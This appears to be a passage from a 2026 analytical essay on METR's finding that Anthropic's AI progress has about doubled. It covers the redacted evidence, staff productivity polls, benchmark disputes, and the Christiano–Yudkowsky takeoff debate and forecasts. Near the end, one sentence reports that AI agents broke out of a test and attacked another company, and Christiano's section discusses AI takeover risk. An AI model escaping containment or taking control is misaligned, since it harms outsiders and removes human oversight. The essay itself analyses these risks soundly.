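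METR combined this with evidence it could not publish, and most of the staff on the project now think that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on tasks with a clear goal. They would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. METR adds that the team still disagrees, and that such an acceleration would have been surprising beforehand, because research has diminishing returns and much of AI progress comes from adding computing power.

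METR is confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not cause the acceleration, so the contribution from everything else grew by a larger factor than total progress did. Suppose growth in computing power used to provide half of Anthropic's progress and still provides the same amount each year. For total progress to double, the other half has to triple. That half includes better algorithms, better training data and anything else researchers do to get more from the same chips.

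METR's guess is that AI is responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. We can use this to estimate the research speed-up, which compares progress with AI to progress without it. If Anthropic's progress is running at twice the old rate and AI causes 80 percent of the increase, then without AI it would be running at 1.2 times the old rate. Dividing 2 by 1.2 gives about 1.7. The answer changes considerably with both inputs:

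| Progress relative to the old rate | Speed-up if AI causes 50% of the increase | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 3 |

This calculation treats the old rate as progress without AI, although Anthropic's researchers already used AI before October 2025. If AI helped them then, the true speed-up is somewhat higher. Given the results of the 2025 trial, the correction for the early part of the period is probably small.

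The timing is a more serious problem. METR dates the acceleration to October 2025, but Claude led less than 1 percent of Anthropic's research as late as February 2026. METR accepts that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, and thinks AI's contribution has grown since. But if those causes persisted, AI's growing contribution should have made progress accelerate throughout the year. The other causes may have faded just as AI took over, which would be something of a coincidence. Or progress may have kept accelerating, with too few models to show it. METR says its estimate could be too low, partly because there are signs that some growth rates have risen further in recent months.

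### What Anthropic's staff reported

Anthropic's staff believe that AI helps them far more than METR's estimate implies. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's most capable internal model said in October that it made them about twelve times as productive, double the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and because a faster employee doesn't make the company faster by the same factor.

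We can estimate the size of the discrepancy with Greenblatt's rule of thumb, in which the pace of research depends almost equally on labour and computing power. Researchers who were twelve times as productive would make research 12^0.55, or about 3.9, times as fast. They would need to be only about 2.6 times as productive to make it 1.7 times as fast.

Overconfidence like that found by METR in 2025 can't explain the whole difference. The programmers in that trial overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5, and dividing twelve by 1.5 still leaves eight. Much of the rest could come from work like the charts, which AI does extremely quickly but nobody would have done without it. People may also have been thinking of the tasks where AI helps most and ignoring the days they spend waiting for experiments to finish.

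Despite all this, METR found the interviews and surveys consistent with a doubling in the pace of progress. The responses suggest a large effect but don't establish its size, since METR could have said the same if the staff had reported a sixfold or twentyfold gain.

### What Anthropic held back

METR submitted a report of about a hundred pages. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't already public, and METR writes that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR could state its highest-level conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and describe in general terms what they covered. The redacted material included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts.

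As a result, outsiders can partly check the AECI trend but have to trust METR on most of the rest, including the 80 percent figure. METR itself says the public must rely on its judgement more than is ideal. The missing evidence might not settle the matter, because METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides are unsure how to combine them.

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, defended the redactions on the day the report appeared. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would give competitors a roadmap and so increase the risk that worries METR. He said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and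 that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". He promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis in the coming weeks.

His argument is strong for details of training methods. It is weaker for a number such as the yearly rate of algorithmic progress, from which a rival could learn little about how to achieve it, though they might learn where to invest. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in secrecy, as McCandlish acknowledges, and outsiders can't tell whether a given redaction protects the public or the company.

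Bot Mutiny mentions two other points about METR's independence. Midway through the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose future access if it criticises a company's redactions. None of this gives much reason to think that METR exaggerated, and wanting to keep its access would, if anything, give it some reason to be gentle.

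### Anthropic's earlier estimates

Anthropic's estimates had been rising for months. In April it said that AI had not come close to doubling the pace of its progress. In August it wrote in its public risk report that AI had sped up research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Benzinga (2026), the company had also become less sure that the speedup was still below 2, because its models had begun to do so well on its most concrete tests that further improvement no longer showed.

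Anthropic was less definite in the private version of its report, which METR was allowed to read, than in the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. The private version's central estimate was an acceleration factor just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used figures in the private version to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators, and thought that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

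In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thinks they may already have crossed its early warning threshold. That threshold is part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for when more capable models require more precautions. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that for Anthropic to consider the threshold met, progress must be running, or be about to run, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The cause must also plausibly be AI, rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

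Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, concludes that Anthropic has probably crossed the threshold. In its prospectus, filed shortly before METR's report came out, Anthropic says only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The benchmark evidence has a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, which is too wide to show which claim is right.

The disagreement is partly due to different baselines. METR's factor of two and the threshold are both relative to Anthropic's past progress, while the August statement compares research with what it would be without AI. If progress has doubled and AI causes 80 percent of the increase, progress is 2 times its past rate but only about 1.7 times what it would be without AI. METR could therefore have been right that the pace had doubled, and Anthropic right that AI had not doubled it. METR still thought that the public report "overall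 understates the level of acceleration", and readers who saw only "not yet by a factor of 2" could not tell how close to two the company's estimate was.

Anthropic also publishes estimates in its system cards, the technical documents that come with each new model. The card for Claude Opus 5.5, which came out in late September, put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, according to Mowshowitz, and did not find that progress had doubled for a sustained period. The card for Claude Haiku 5.5 put it at 1.7 times. METR's estimate of 1.9 is higher because it includes models that Anthropic has not released.

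### Why public data show less acceleration

In public data, progress in 2026 looks fast but no faster than in 2025. Record scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by about 14 to 16 points a year from 2024 to September 2026. Epoch AI found an acceleration that began in 2024. METR's baseline starts in March of that year, so METR is describing a second acceleration on top of the first.

Unreleased models explain only a little of the difference. METR had data on three that Anthropic finished training between July and October, listed in its report as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Including them raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 times the old rate, which over one year adds about ten weeks of progress at that rate. Even without them, Anthropic's progress looks much faster than before.

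A LessWrong commenter redrew METR's chart in several ways and found that some of the unreleased models were not very far ahead of public ones (dprkay, 2026, *dprkay's Shortform*). Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 have the same dates as public models and score only 1.6 to 1.7 points higher, a lead of about three weeks at the recent trend of 29 points a year. The commenter thinks each of the two is a different version of the same underlying model as its public counterpart. Model 4 scored much higher, and the commenter guesses that it belongs to the larger Mythos family.

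Scores also miss some of the advantages insiders have over the public. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who argues that AI companies can use vastly more computing power to run their models than customers do, so they get more out of even the same model.

Much of the remaining dispute is about Mythos Preview. The LessWrong commenter reads the data as a jump when that model appeared, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before. The commenter accepts that METR's data rule out a jump alone, but says they fit a jump plus a steeper slope quite well. If the old slope was about 15 points a year, the new one would be about 25, and the jump would account for most of the other four or five points in METR's figure of 29. A forecast for 2027 should then use 25 points a year, unless Anthropic can produce another jump.

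Such a jump can have ordinary explanations. In the spring Todd noted that Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests it was about five times as large. Model size can't keep growing at that rate, so he thought the jump was mostly progress that would otherwise have come later. He did not think AI was already speeding up Anthropic's research enough to explain the jump. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* considers the same explanation and adds that Anthropic may tune its models to its internal benchmarks, which would make its scores look better than Epoch's independent ones.

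METR's later findings count against the first explanation, because METR had the company's records and is confident that training compute did not grow faster. They count less against the second, because the AECI is still Anthropic's own index and METR notes that its benchmarks are increasingly saturated.

METR's estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when it included models from all developers, and ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable ways of analysing the data. METR suggests two possible reasons for the drop to 1.4. Anthropic's early scores may have been too low, which would make some of its later progress an illusion. Or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, so that including them makes the comparison worse.

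Catching up with the record could also explain some of Anthropic's acceleration, but not all of it. If the record rises by 15 points in a year and Anthropic's best model goes from five points behind it to level with it, Anthropic gains 20 points, even though the most advanced AI is improving no faster than before. To gain 29 points this way, Anthropic would have had to start 14 points behind, which is almost a year of progress, and it was already one of the leading developers in October 2025.

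If the acceleration is real, the public record should start to show it as the unreleased models come out. Claude Fable 5.2's score of 174 in mid-November is consistent with that, but it is only one release. On 20 November METR published a separate study of public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure", so better tests may be needed before the public record can show an acceleration.

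### How far the evidence reaches

Benchmarks mostly consist of tasks that a computer can check, which METR gives as one reason it may have overestimated the acceleration. In METR's own experience with the agent in 2025, code passed the tests but failed the reviews, which shows how wide the gap between the two can be. Progress on messier work may not have doubled. But METR also says the AECI has sometimes understated growth in models' real-world abilities, and software security in the summer of 2026 looks like an example.

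Anthropic has clearly reached the first few stages between AI-written code and an intelligence explosion. AI writes most of the company's code, completes many of the tasks people delegate to it, and helps researchers get more done. METR's report is the best public evidence for the next stage, faster overall progress, but only at one company. OpenAI's figures on its research intern show how much its agents can do, but not how much faster its models are improving as a result. The public record across all developers does not yet show that the field as a whole has sped up again.

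The evidence does not show a self-sustaining loop. If the speed-up settled at a factor of 1.7, the loop would have about 40% of the strength needed to sustain itself, which is within the range of the September estimates. If the speed-up is still rising, the loop is stronger than that.

Full recursive self-improvement is further away. Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI speeds up their work mainly as an assistant. METR found that AI can't yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model, according to ETV Bharat. But the researchers described "signs of life", which METR takes to mean that such contributions could come soon.

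METR also looked for bottlenecks that might stop progress over the next twelve months, such as a shortage of data, chips for experiments, or ideas for better algorithms. It found no convincing evidence of a serious one, and therefore sees a significant risk that progress will accelerate further. This is probably the report's most important finding on whether the loop will become self-sustaining. It is also one of the least certain, because METR changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as Anthropic provided more information, and Anthropic redacted the details.

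## Whether events have borne out the slow-takeoff camp

So far, the people who expected a slow takeoff have been right about steady gains in capability and about large revenue before AGI. They also expected weaker AI to transform the world before superintelligence arrived, and that hasn't happened. It may never happen, because by November 2026 Christiano himself put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three, while world output was growing at its usual 3 percent. The slow-takeoff camp's successes are also weaker evidence than they look, because the other camp made few forecasts that the years since 2023 could refute. The dispute will get its first direct test if AI research speeds up further.

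### The argument for vindication

The case that the slow camp has won goes roughly like this:

1. The slow camp predicted that AI would improve without jumps, that it would attract large revenue and investment before AGI, and that systems well short of AGI would be useful.
2. The fast camp predicted that these things would not happen.
3. They happened.
4. Events therefore favour the slow camp.

The third premise is mostly true. No step on the Epoch index equaled ten years of earlier progress, OpenAI and Anthropic take in about $131 billion a year, and customers pay for systems that still make many mistakes.

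The first premise is also true. In 2021 Christiano wrote that deep learning was then useless for virtually all tasks, but that he expected it to overtake people and other software fairly soon in a huge range of important domains. He predicted that AI systems' performance would grow "relatively continuously and predictably". He also said he was not predicting a gradual emergence of risk, so the sudden wave of software flaws in 2026 doesn't count against him.

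His forecasts about money were also fairly good. He said it would be crazy for someone to spend $1 billion and then take in $100 billion a year. Nobody has done that, and OpenAI and Anthropic still spend more than they take in. But revenue has probably grown faster than he pictured. He guessed that the value of machine translation would mostly grow less than threefold a year, whereas the combined revenue of the leading AI companies more than tripled in both 2024 and 2025. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) puts the annualised revenue of Anthropic's coding agent at over $2.5 billion, little more than a year after its release.

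Christiano expected smooth progress in fields with many researchers and jumps in fields with few. One critic in the 2021 debate doubted that this prediction meant much, because it depends on where one draws the boundary of the field. When the Wright brothers started, flight was a crowded field if it included balloons and airships, but a nearly empty one if it included only machines heavier than air. After any sudden advance, a defender of the prediction could say that the winning technique had been an uncrowded field of its own. Christiano answered that a new technique usually starts out worse than the one it will replace, and that in important fields people notice it and invest in it before it catches up. He gave solar power, digital computers and deep learning as examples.

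The critic also suggested that new ideas mostly change the slope of progress, because the first version of an invention is often only slightly better than what already exists. This fits the reasoning models of September 2024 fairly well. They brought a jump worth less than two years of progress, and the Epoch index has risen about twice as fast since 2024 as before. Christiano had said that a view like the critic's was broadly compatible with his own. But someone who took "predictably" to mean that the old trend would continue would have expected only about half the progress that followed.

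The argument for vindication also leaves out the slow camp's most distinctive prediction. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano wrote that "merely very powerful" AI would be enough to bring economic growth of, say, 50 percent a year, and that it would probably come years before incredibly powerful AI. Economic growth had not come close to that rate by late 2026.

### What the fast camp put on record

The second premise is the weakest. In 2021 Christiano offered to bet with Yudkowsky on any topic in AI, science or technology that Yudkowsky chose. Yudkowsky replied that his own story was "business as usual until the world starts to end sharply", while Christiano's was smooth growth until that growth ended the world. He said they would both extrapolate straight lines wherever they could find them for the next few years. He thought trends might continue or might break, and he didn't claim to know which.

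He suggested that Christiano publish his view of the next five years and collect the credit if it proved right. Christiano thought this would achieve little without a rival forecast to compare it with. If he called twenty events unlikely and two of them happened, nobody could tell whether Yudkowsky would have done better. He preferred to find several events to which he gave 5 percent and Yudkowsky gave 20. If none of five such events happened, the result would favour Christiano by a factor of (0.95/0.80)^5, or about 2.4.

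Christiano also said that if the two views agreed about the near future, Yudkowsky should not claim five years later that the world had looked the way he said. That is correct, but Christiano's supporters should not claim this either, because ordinary progress until 2026 favours neither view if both predicted it.

Yudkowsky did make a few predictions. He said he would "very tentatively guess" that AGI would kill everyone before self-driving cars were commercialised. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities, so on an ordinary reading he was wrong, although a commenter at the time took him to mean cars that can drive anywhere. He also thought that machine translation might suddenly spread to far more users without anyone necessarily making much money from it. As the translation example shows, he and Christiano found it so hard to bet because Christiano cared most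 about revenue, while Yudkowsky expected the abrupt changes to come in what AI could do.

Christiano was not very confident in his own side either. His 30 percent for a fast takeoff, as defined by doublings, came from the same period. He gave 10 to 20 percent to the more extreme kind that Yudkowsky imagined, and similar probabilities to several other strange outcomes, including no singularity at all. If a fast takeoff does happen, someone who gave it 90 percent will have done better than Christiano by a factor of three. That is a real difference, but Christiano did not rule the outcome out.

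### The Olympiad bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky did find one clear disagreement, about when AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Christiano first said this was significantly more than five years away and put the chance of it happening by the end of 2025 at under 4 percent. For the bet, he settled on 8 percent, while Yudkowsky said at least 16 percent. AI systems reached the standard in July 2025, so Yudkowsky won.

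Yudkowsky had given the event at least twice the probability that Christiano had, so the result favours him by a factor of two or more. On Christiano's earlier figure, the factor would be at least four. If AI had failed, the result would have favoured Christiano by a factor of only about 1.1 (0.92/0.84). Christiano's error was not unusual. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) notes that superforecasters (people with a proven record of good predictions) gave the same event a 2.3 percent chance in a 2022 tournament.

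A single bet can easily come down to luck. This one also mostly tested how fast AI would improve at mathematics, and AI could win a gold medal earlier than expected without a sudden jump in ability. Christiano had said in 2021 that a gold medal might come well before any massive economic impact, so the result doesn't bear on his economic claims.

Yudkowsky's reasons matter more than his odds. He suspected that theorem-proving lacked a key technique, as computer Go had before researchers combined neural networks with search, and that several hard problems would be solved in quick succession once someone found it. Christiano was extrapolating a roughly linear trend from published results. Reasoning models first appeared in September 2024, and within a year two separate systems based on language models had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. This looks more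 like what Yudkowsky expected, at least within mathematics.

### Whether the test has begun

In 2025 the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris started a discussion on LessWrong about what the fast camp had got wrong. Yudkowsky had once argued that a village idiot and Einstein are very close together on a scale of all possible minds. He now accepted he had been wrong about how long AI would take to go from seeming like a village idiot to seeming like Einstein.

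One participant reread part of the 2021 exchange and judged Christiano slightly ahead, because he had predicted more revenue, investment and impact before AGI, and smoother improvement in coding. The participant also thought Yudkowsky had won the Olympiad bet and Christiano had been wrong about the chip company Nvidia. Scoring the two was difficult, the participant found, because Yudkowsky had mostly avoided confident predictions.

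Another participant objected that it was too early to score the predictions. The old debate was about how fast things would move once AI was far more advanced than any existing system, and since AI had not visibly affected world output, takeoff in Christiano's sense had not started. A third thought takeoff had started, but under conditions nobody had modelled. The AI that arrived was better than most people at some tasks and worse at others, and it was already making programmers and mathematicians more productive without being AGI. The objector replied that if this was a takeoff, it was a fast one in Christiano's sense, because AI had not yet transformed the world.

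In a separate discussion, someone else made the main reply to the vindication argument, which is that the fast camp always expected the abrupt phase to begin when AI became good enough to do AI research and improve itself. On whether progress before that point would be smooth or jumpy, the fast camp had no firm view. This person admitted that the smoothness was a mild surprise, but thought it had little to do with the historical debate.

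The fast camp's reply predates these events. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that he expected the real foom to come when a system understood AI theory well enough to rewrite the textbooks, and no system had reached that point by 2026. But he also expected the foom to take "weeks or hours", and people who worked with him remember an even stronger claim. One former MIRI employee understood him to mean that AI would go from being almost incapable of intellectual work to being able to overpower humanity within days, weeks or months. This person thinks many predictions that people around MIRI made at the time only make sense if one believes this.

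Scott Alexander once illustrated a fast takeoff with an AI that is as smart as a cow on 1 January and by 1 February has proved the Riemann hypothesis and started building a ring around the sun. In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude's help, and Williams reports that others have independently verified the proof. By then nobody had started building a ring around the sun, and more than three and a half years had passed since the release of GPT-4, which was already much more useful for intellectual work than the cow-level AI in Alexander's example.

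The claim that AI would go from useless to overwhelming in a matter of weeks is false, since AI has done a great deal of intellectual work for years without overpowering anyone. The narrower claim, that the last part of this progress will take weeks once AI can do AI research without people, remains untested. The main reply in defense of the fast view therefore keeps the narrower claim but gives up the broader one. This matters because the broader claim was a reason to expect that nobody would have powerful but manageable AI to study before dangerous AI arrived.

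Christiano's broader complaint was that if a view allows a break at any moment, time passing without one must count as evidence against it. Suppose the fast view implied a 10 percent chance of a dramatic break each year, and the slow view implied no chance. Five quiet years would then favour the slow view by a factor of 1/0.9^5, or about 1.7. But if the fast view allows no break until AI can do most AI research, quiet years before that point are not evidence against it. Whether the complaint succeeds therefore depends on which version a person held. The record from 2021 suggests that Yudkowsky's view was somewhere in between. He thought particular trends could break at any time, but he did not expect the final break at any particular time.

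People who make the reply now have to say where the threshold is. If it is the point at which AI substantially speeds up AI research, Anthropic has passed it, and METR found that the pace of progress there had doubled, which is remarkable but not a foom. If it is the point at which research needs no people, AI has not reached it yet. One sceptic of sudden thresholds found it hard to imagine that things would go foom when AI went from automating 99.99 percent of their work to automating all of it. The arithmetic of bottlenecks supports this, since research that needs people for only 5 percent of the work could already run up to 20 times as fast. Progress should therefore become dramatically faster before full automation, unless AI goes from assisting with research to doing nearly all of it in a single step. The whole sequence might still take only a few months.

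### Christiano's position in November 2026

In November 2026 Christiano gave three lectures in Toronto and a long interview to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argues that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, and a meaningful risk within six to twelve months. He defines a takeover as AI systems pursuing their own goals and deciding what happens on Earth, with people no longer able to stop them. He thinks the chance of a takeover would be roughly 50% if developers built AI as fast and easily as they could. He hopes it is much lower in practice because they will be more careful, and he stresses that any such number is a subjective opinion.

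In a 2026 interview, Paul Christiano gave about a one in three chance that superintelligence will exist within a year if nobody slows down, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. Three years earlier, he gave much lower chances of 15 percent by 2030 and 40 percent by 2040, according to Patel's summary in *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*. Fifteen percent over seven years is about 2.3 percent a year, so if the two forecasts are about similar systems, his estimate for the coming year is now about fourteen times as high.

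The autumn developments that changed his mind the most were METR's report and how well AI had begun to do at research in mathematics and computer science. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports his view that AI brought more advances in mathematics during October than the previous decade had. He asked what would happen if the same occurred in machine learning. He accepts that machine learning is messier than mathematics and depends more on computing power, but it also gets far more money and attention, because the AI companies are trying to automate it.

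The comparison with mathematics is suggestive but imperfect, because a computer can check a proof within minutes, whereas researchers often have to train a model to learn whether a new method works. Pure mathematics also has no close equivalent to the obstacles that METR looked for at Anthropic, such as a shortage of chips for experiments.

Christiano told Patel that he is happy with much of what he has written about AI, and that his most obvious mistake was expecting far slower progress. Someone could be wrong about the timing by ten years and still be right that AI would improve smoothly. But if Kokotajlo is right about how long weaker systems need to spread, being wrong about the timing can also make someone wrong about the shape of takeoff.

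He has also become less hopeful that there will be warning. In 2018 he thought that policymakers would see the transformation well before the most dangerous systems existed. He now says that AI companies' risk assessment and governance are probably not mature enough for them to notice when things start to go badly wrong, and he sees "very little chance" that the transition will look smooth. Mowshowitz finds that, apart from the timing, the world Christiano describes is remarkably close to the one he might have described in 2016. That holds for the dangers, which are still automated research, loss of control and stolen models, but not for the economy, since in 2018 Christiano expected superintelligence to arrive in a world that was already growing explosively.

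Anthropic's sales growth slowed sharply in the same months that METR found the company improving its models twice as fast as before, a mismatch the interview also covered. This fits poorly with the second step of Christiano's original argument, in which slightly better systems are worth correspondingly more. Part of the explanation is that the best models in METR's data were not yet on sale, and price cuts and the timing of large contracts can also distort a single quarter. If the gap persists once customers can buy those models, it will be evidence that capability and economic value can grow at quite different rates.

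### How forecasters reacted to METR's report

The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads, changed its forecasts more than once in 2026. In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues moved his median date for an AI that could replace a company's human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had hardly changed. Five days after METR published its findings, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows down. They define this as AI so good at research that a company would rather rely on it alone than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance to AI that can do all white-collar work before 2028.

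They used several methods to estimate when the superhuman researcher will arrive:

| Method | Predicted date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research that AI does at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per point of the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
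| Keep only the runs of their own model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The dates are close together, but the methods behind them are far from independent. Nearly all the methods depend on about a year of events at Anthropic, and two use staff reports or Anthropic's own ratings of its research. If those data exaggerate the trend, most of the dates are too early.

The last row has another problem. Like the calculation from METR's figures in the previous section, it puts the research speed-up at 1.7. In August, the group's most aggressive model gave less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November. Keeping only the runs that reached it means relying on the most extreme runs of a model that has just predicted badly. Suppose that in August the group had seen a 10 percent chance that the model was wrong in some basic way, and a 30 percent chance of a 1.7 speed-up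 if it was. After seeing the speed-up, they should put the chance that the model is wrong at 0.03/(0.03 + 0.036), or about 45 percent. Lifland and colleagues looked for the reasons their model had failed but reached no firm conclusion, and they presented the filtered model as only one method among several. When they also required the model to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May, it predicted later dates.

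Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline rather than a possibility. He also thinks many of them should have accepted the evidence months earlier, since METR largely confirmed what Anthropic and OpenAI had already said publicly. This criticism is a little unfair, because outside confirmation of a company's claims is useful, especially when the company is selling shares. Patel also changed his forecast and now expects superintelligence by 2030.

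Williams, a philosopher who calls himself a responsible AI sceptic, also wrote after METR's report. He accepts that AI has improved rapidly and that no mysterious feature of human minds keeps machines from matching them. But he doubts that AI will improve itself, become superintelligent and transform the world all within a few years, partly because extraordinary events are rare and a claim that one is coming needs extraordinary evidence. He concedes that none of the sceptical arguments he knows of is decisive. He thinks they show at most that the changes will be slower, more uneven and smaller than believers expect, and the best of them are not arguments against the direction of change.

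He adds that the believers have forecast better than many of their critics. His example is Kokotajlo, whose 2021 scenario for the years to 2026 has held up surprisingly well. Kokotajlo expects a fast takeoff in Christiano's sense, so someone on that side of the debate predicted those five years fairly accurately. This is another reason to doubt that the period refuted their view.

Narayanan and Naam object that faster research at one company is a long way from a runaway loop, and their objection still applies after METR's report. It challenges the claim that an explosion has begun, but it gives no particular support to the slow-takeoff camp, since there may be no takeoff, fast or slow, if the loop never becomes strong enough.

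### Steady progress and an unchanged world

The slow camp could be right about steady progress and wrong about nearly everything it expected to follow, simply because adoption takes time. Suppose a typical business takes two years to put a new generation of AI to proper use. In September 2026 the best public model scored 167 on the Epoch index, and the best model of two years earlier had scored about 137, so this business is about 30 points behind. If progress speeds up to 60 points a year and adoption still takes two years, the business will end up 120 points behind, even if progress never jumps suddenly. The faster AI improves, the less the economy reflects what the newest systems can do, and the less it will have changed when superintelligence arrives.

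Programmers adopted AI coding tools within months, which supports Christiano's view that businesses will take up AI products faster than earlier ones. Most other work has been slower to change.

The slow camp's predictions could also be right in a looser sense. Christiano wrote in 2018 that incredibly powerful AI would emerge in a world where "crazy stuff is already happening". By late 2026, AI had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, AI agents had broken out of a test and attacked another company, and two AI developers had gone from almost no revenue to $131 billion a year. Most people in 2018 would probably have called that crazy. But economic growth is still far below 50 percent a year, and the argument that weaker systems are nearly as valuable as stronger ones requires a rate closer to that.

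If superintelligence arrives by the end of 2027, a four-year doubling of world output will not come first, because growth is still near 3 percent a year. The fast camp's main respondent was already willing to bet at two to one that Christiano's prediction about doublings would fail, reasoning that AI was improving much faster than it was producing economic value.

The prediction could still come true in one way. Suppose that output grows as the IMF expects in 2026 and 2027, and that superintelligence appears at the end of 2027 but takes some time to build factories and robots. Output then grows by 25 percent in 2028, 51 percent in 2029 and 100 percent in 2030. From 2026 to 2029, output would slightly more than double, so the takeoff would be slow by Christiano's definition, which doesn't mention AI. But the whole point of the slow camp's prediction would have failed, because nearly all of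 the growth would come after superintelligence, and people would have had no transformed economy to warn them beforehand.

The slow camp's original picture is most likely to prove right if the sceptics are right about speed. If superintelligence is still fifteen or twenty years away, weaker systems will have time to spread, and world output might well double over four years before it doubles in one. Christiano's 2018 forecast and his 2026 forecast are therefore in tension, since the more likely superintelligence is to arrive within a year, the less likely it is that very powerful AI will have transformed the world first.
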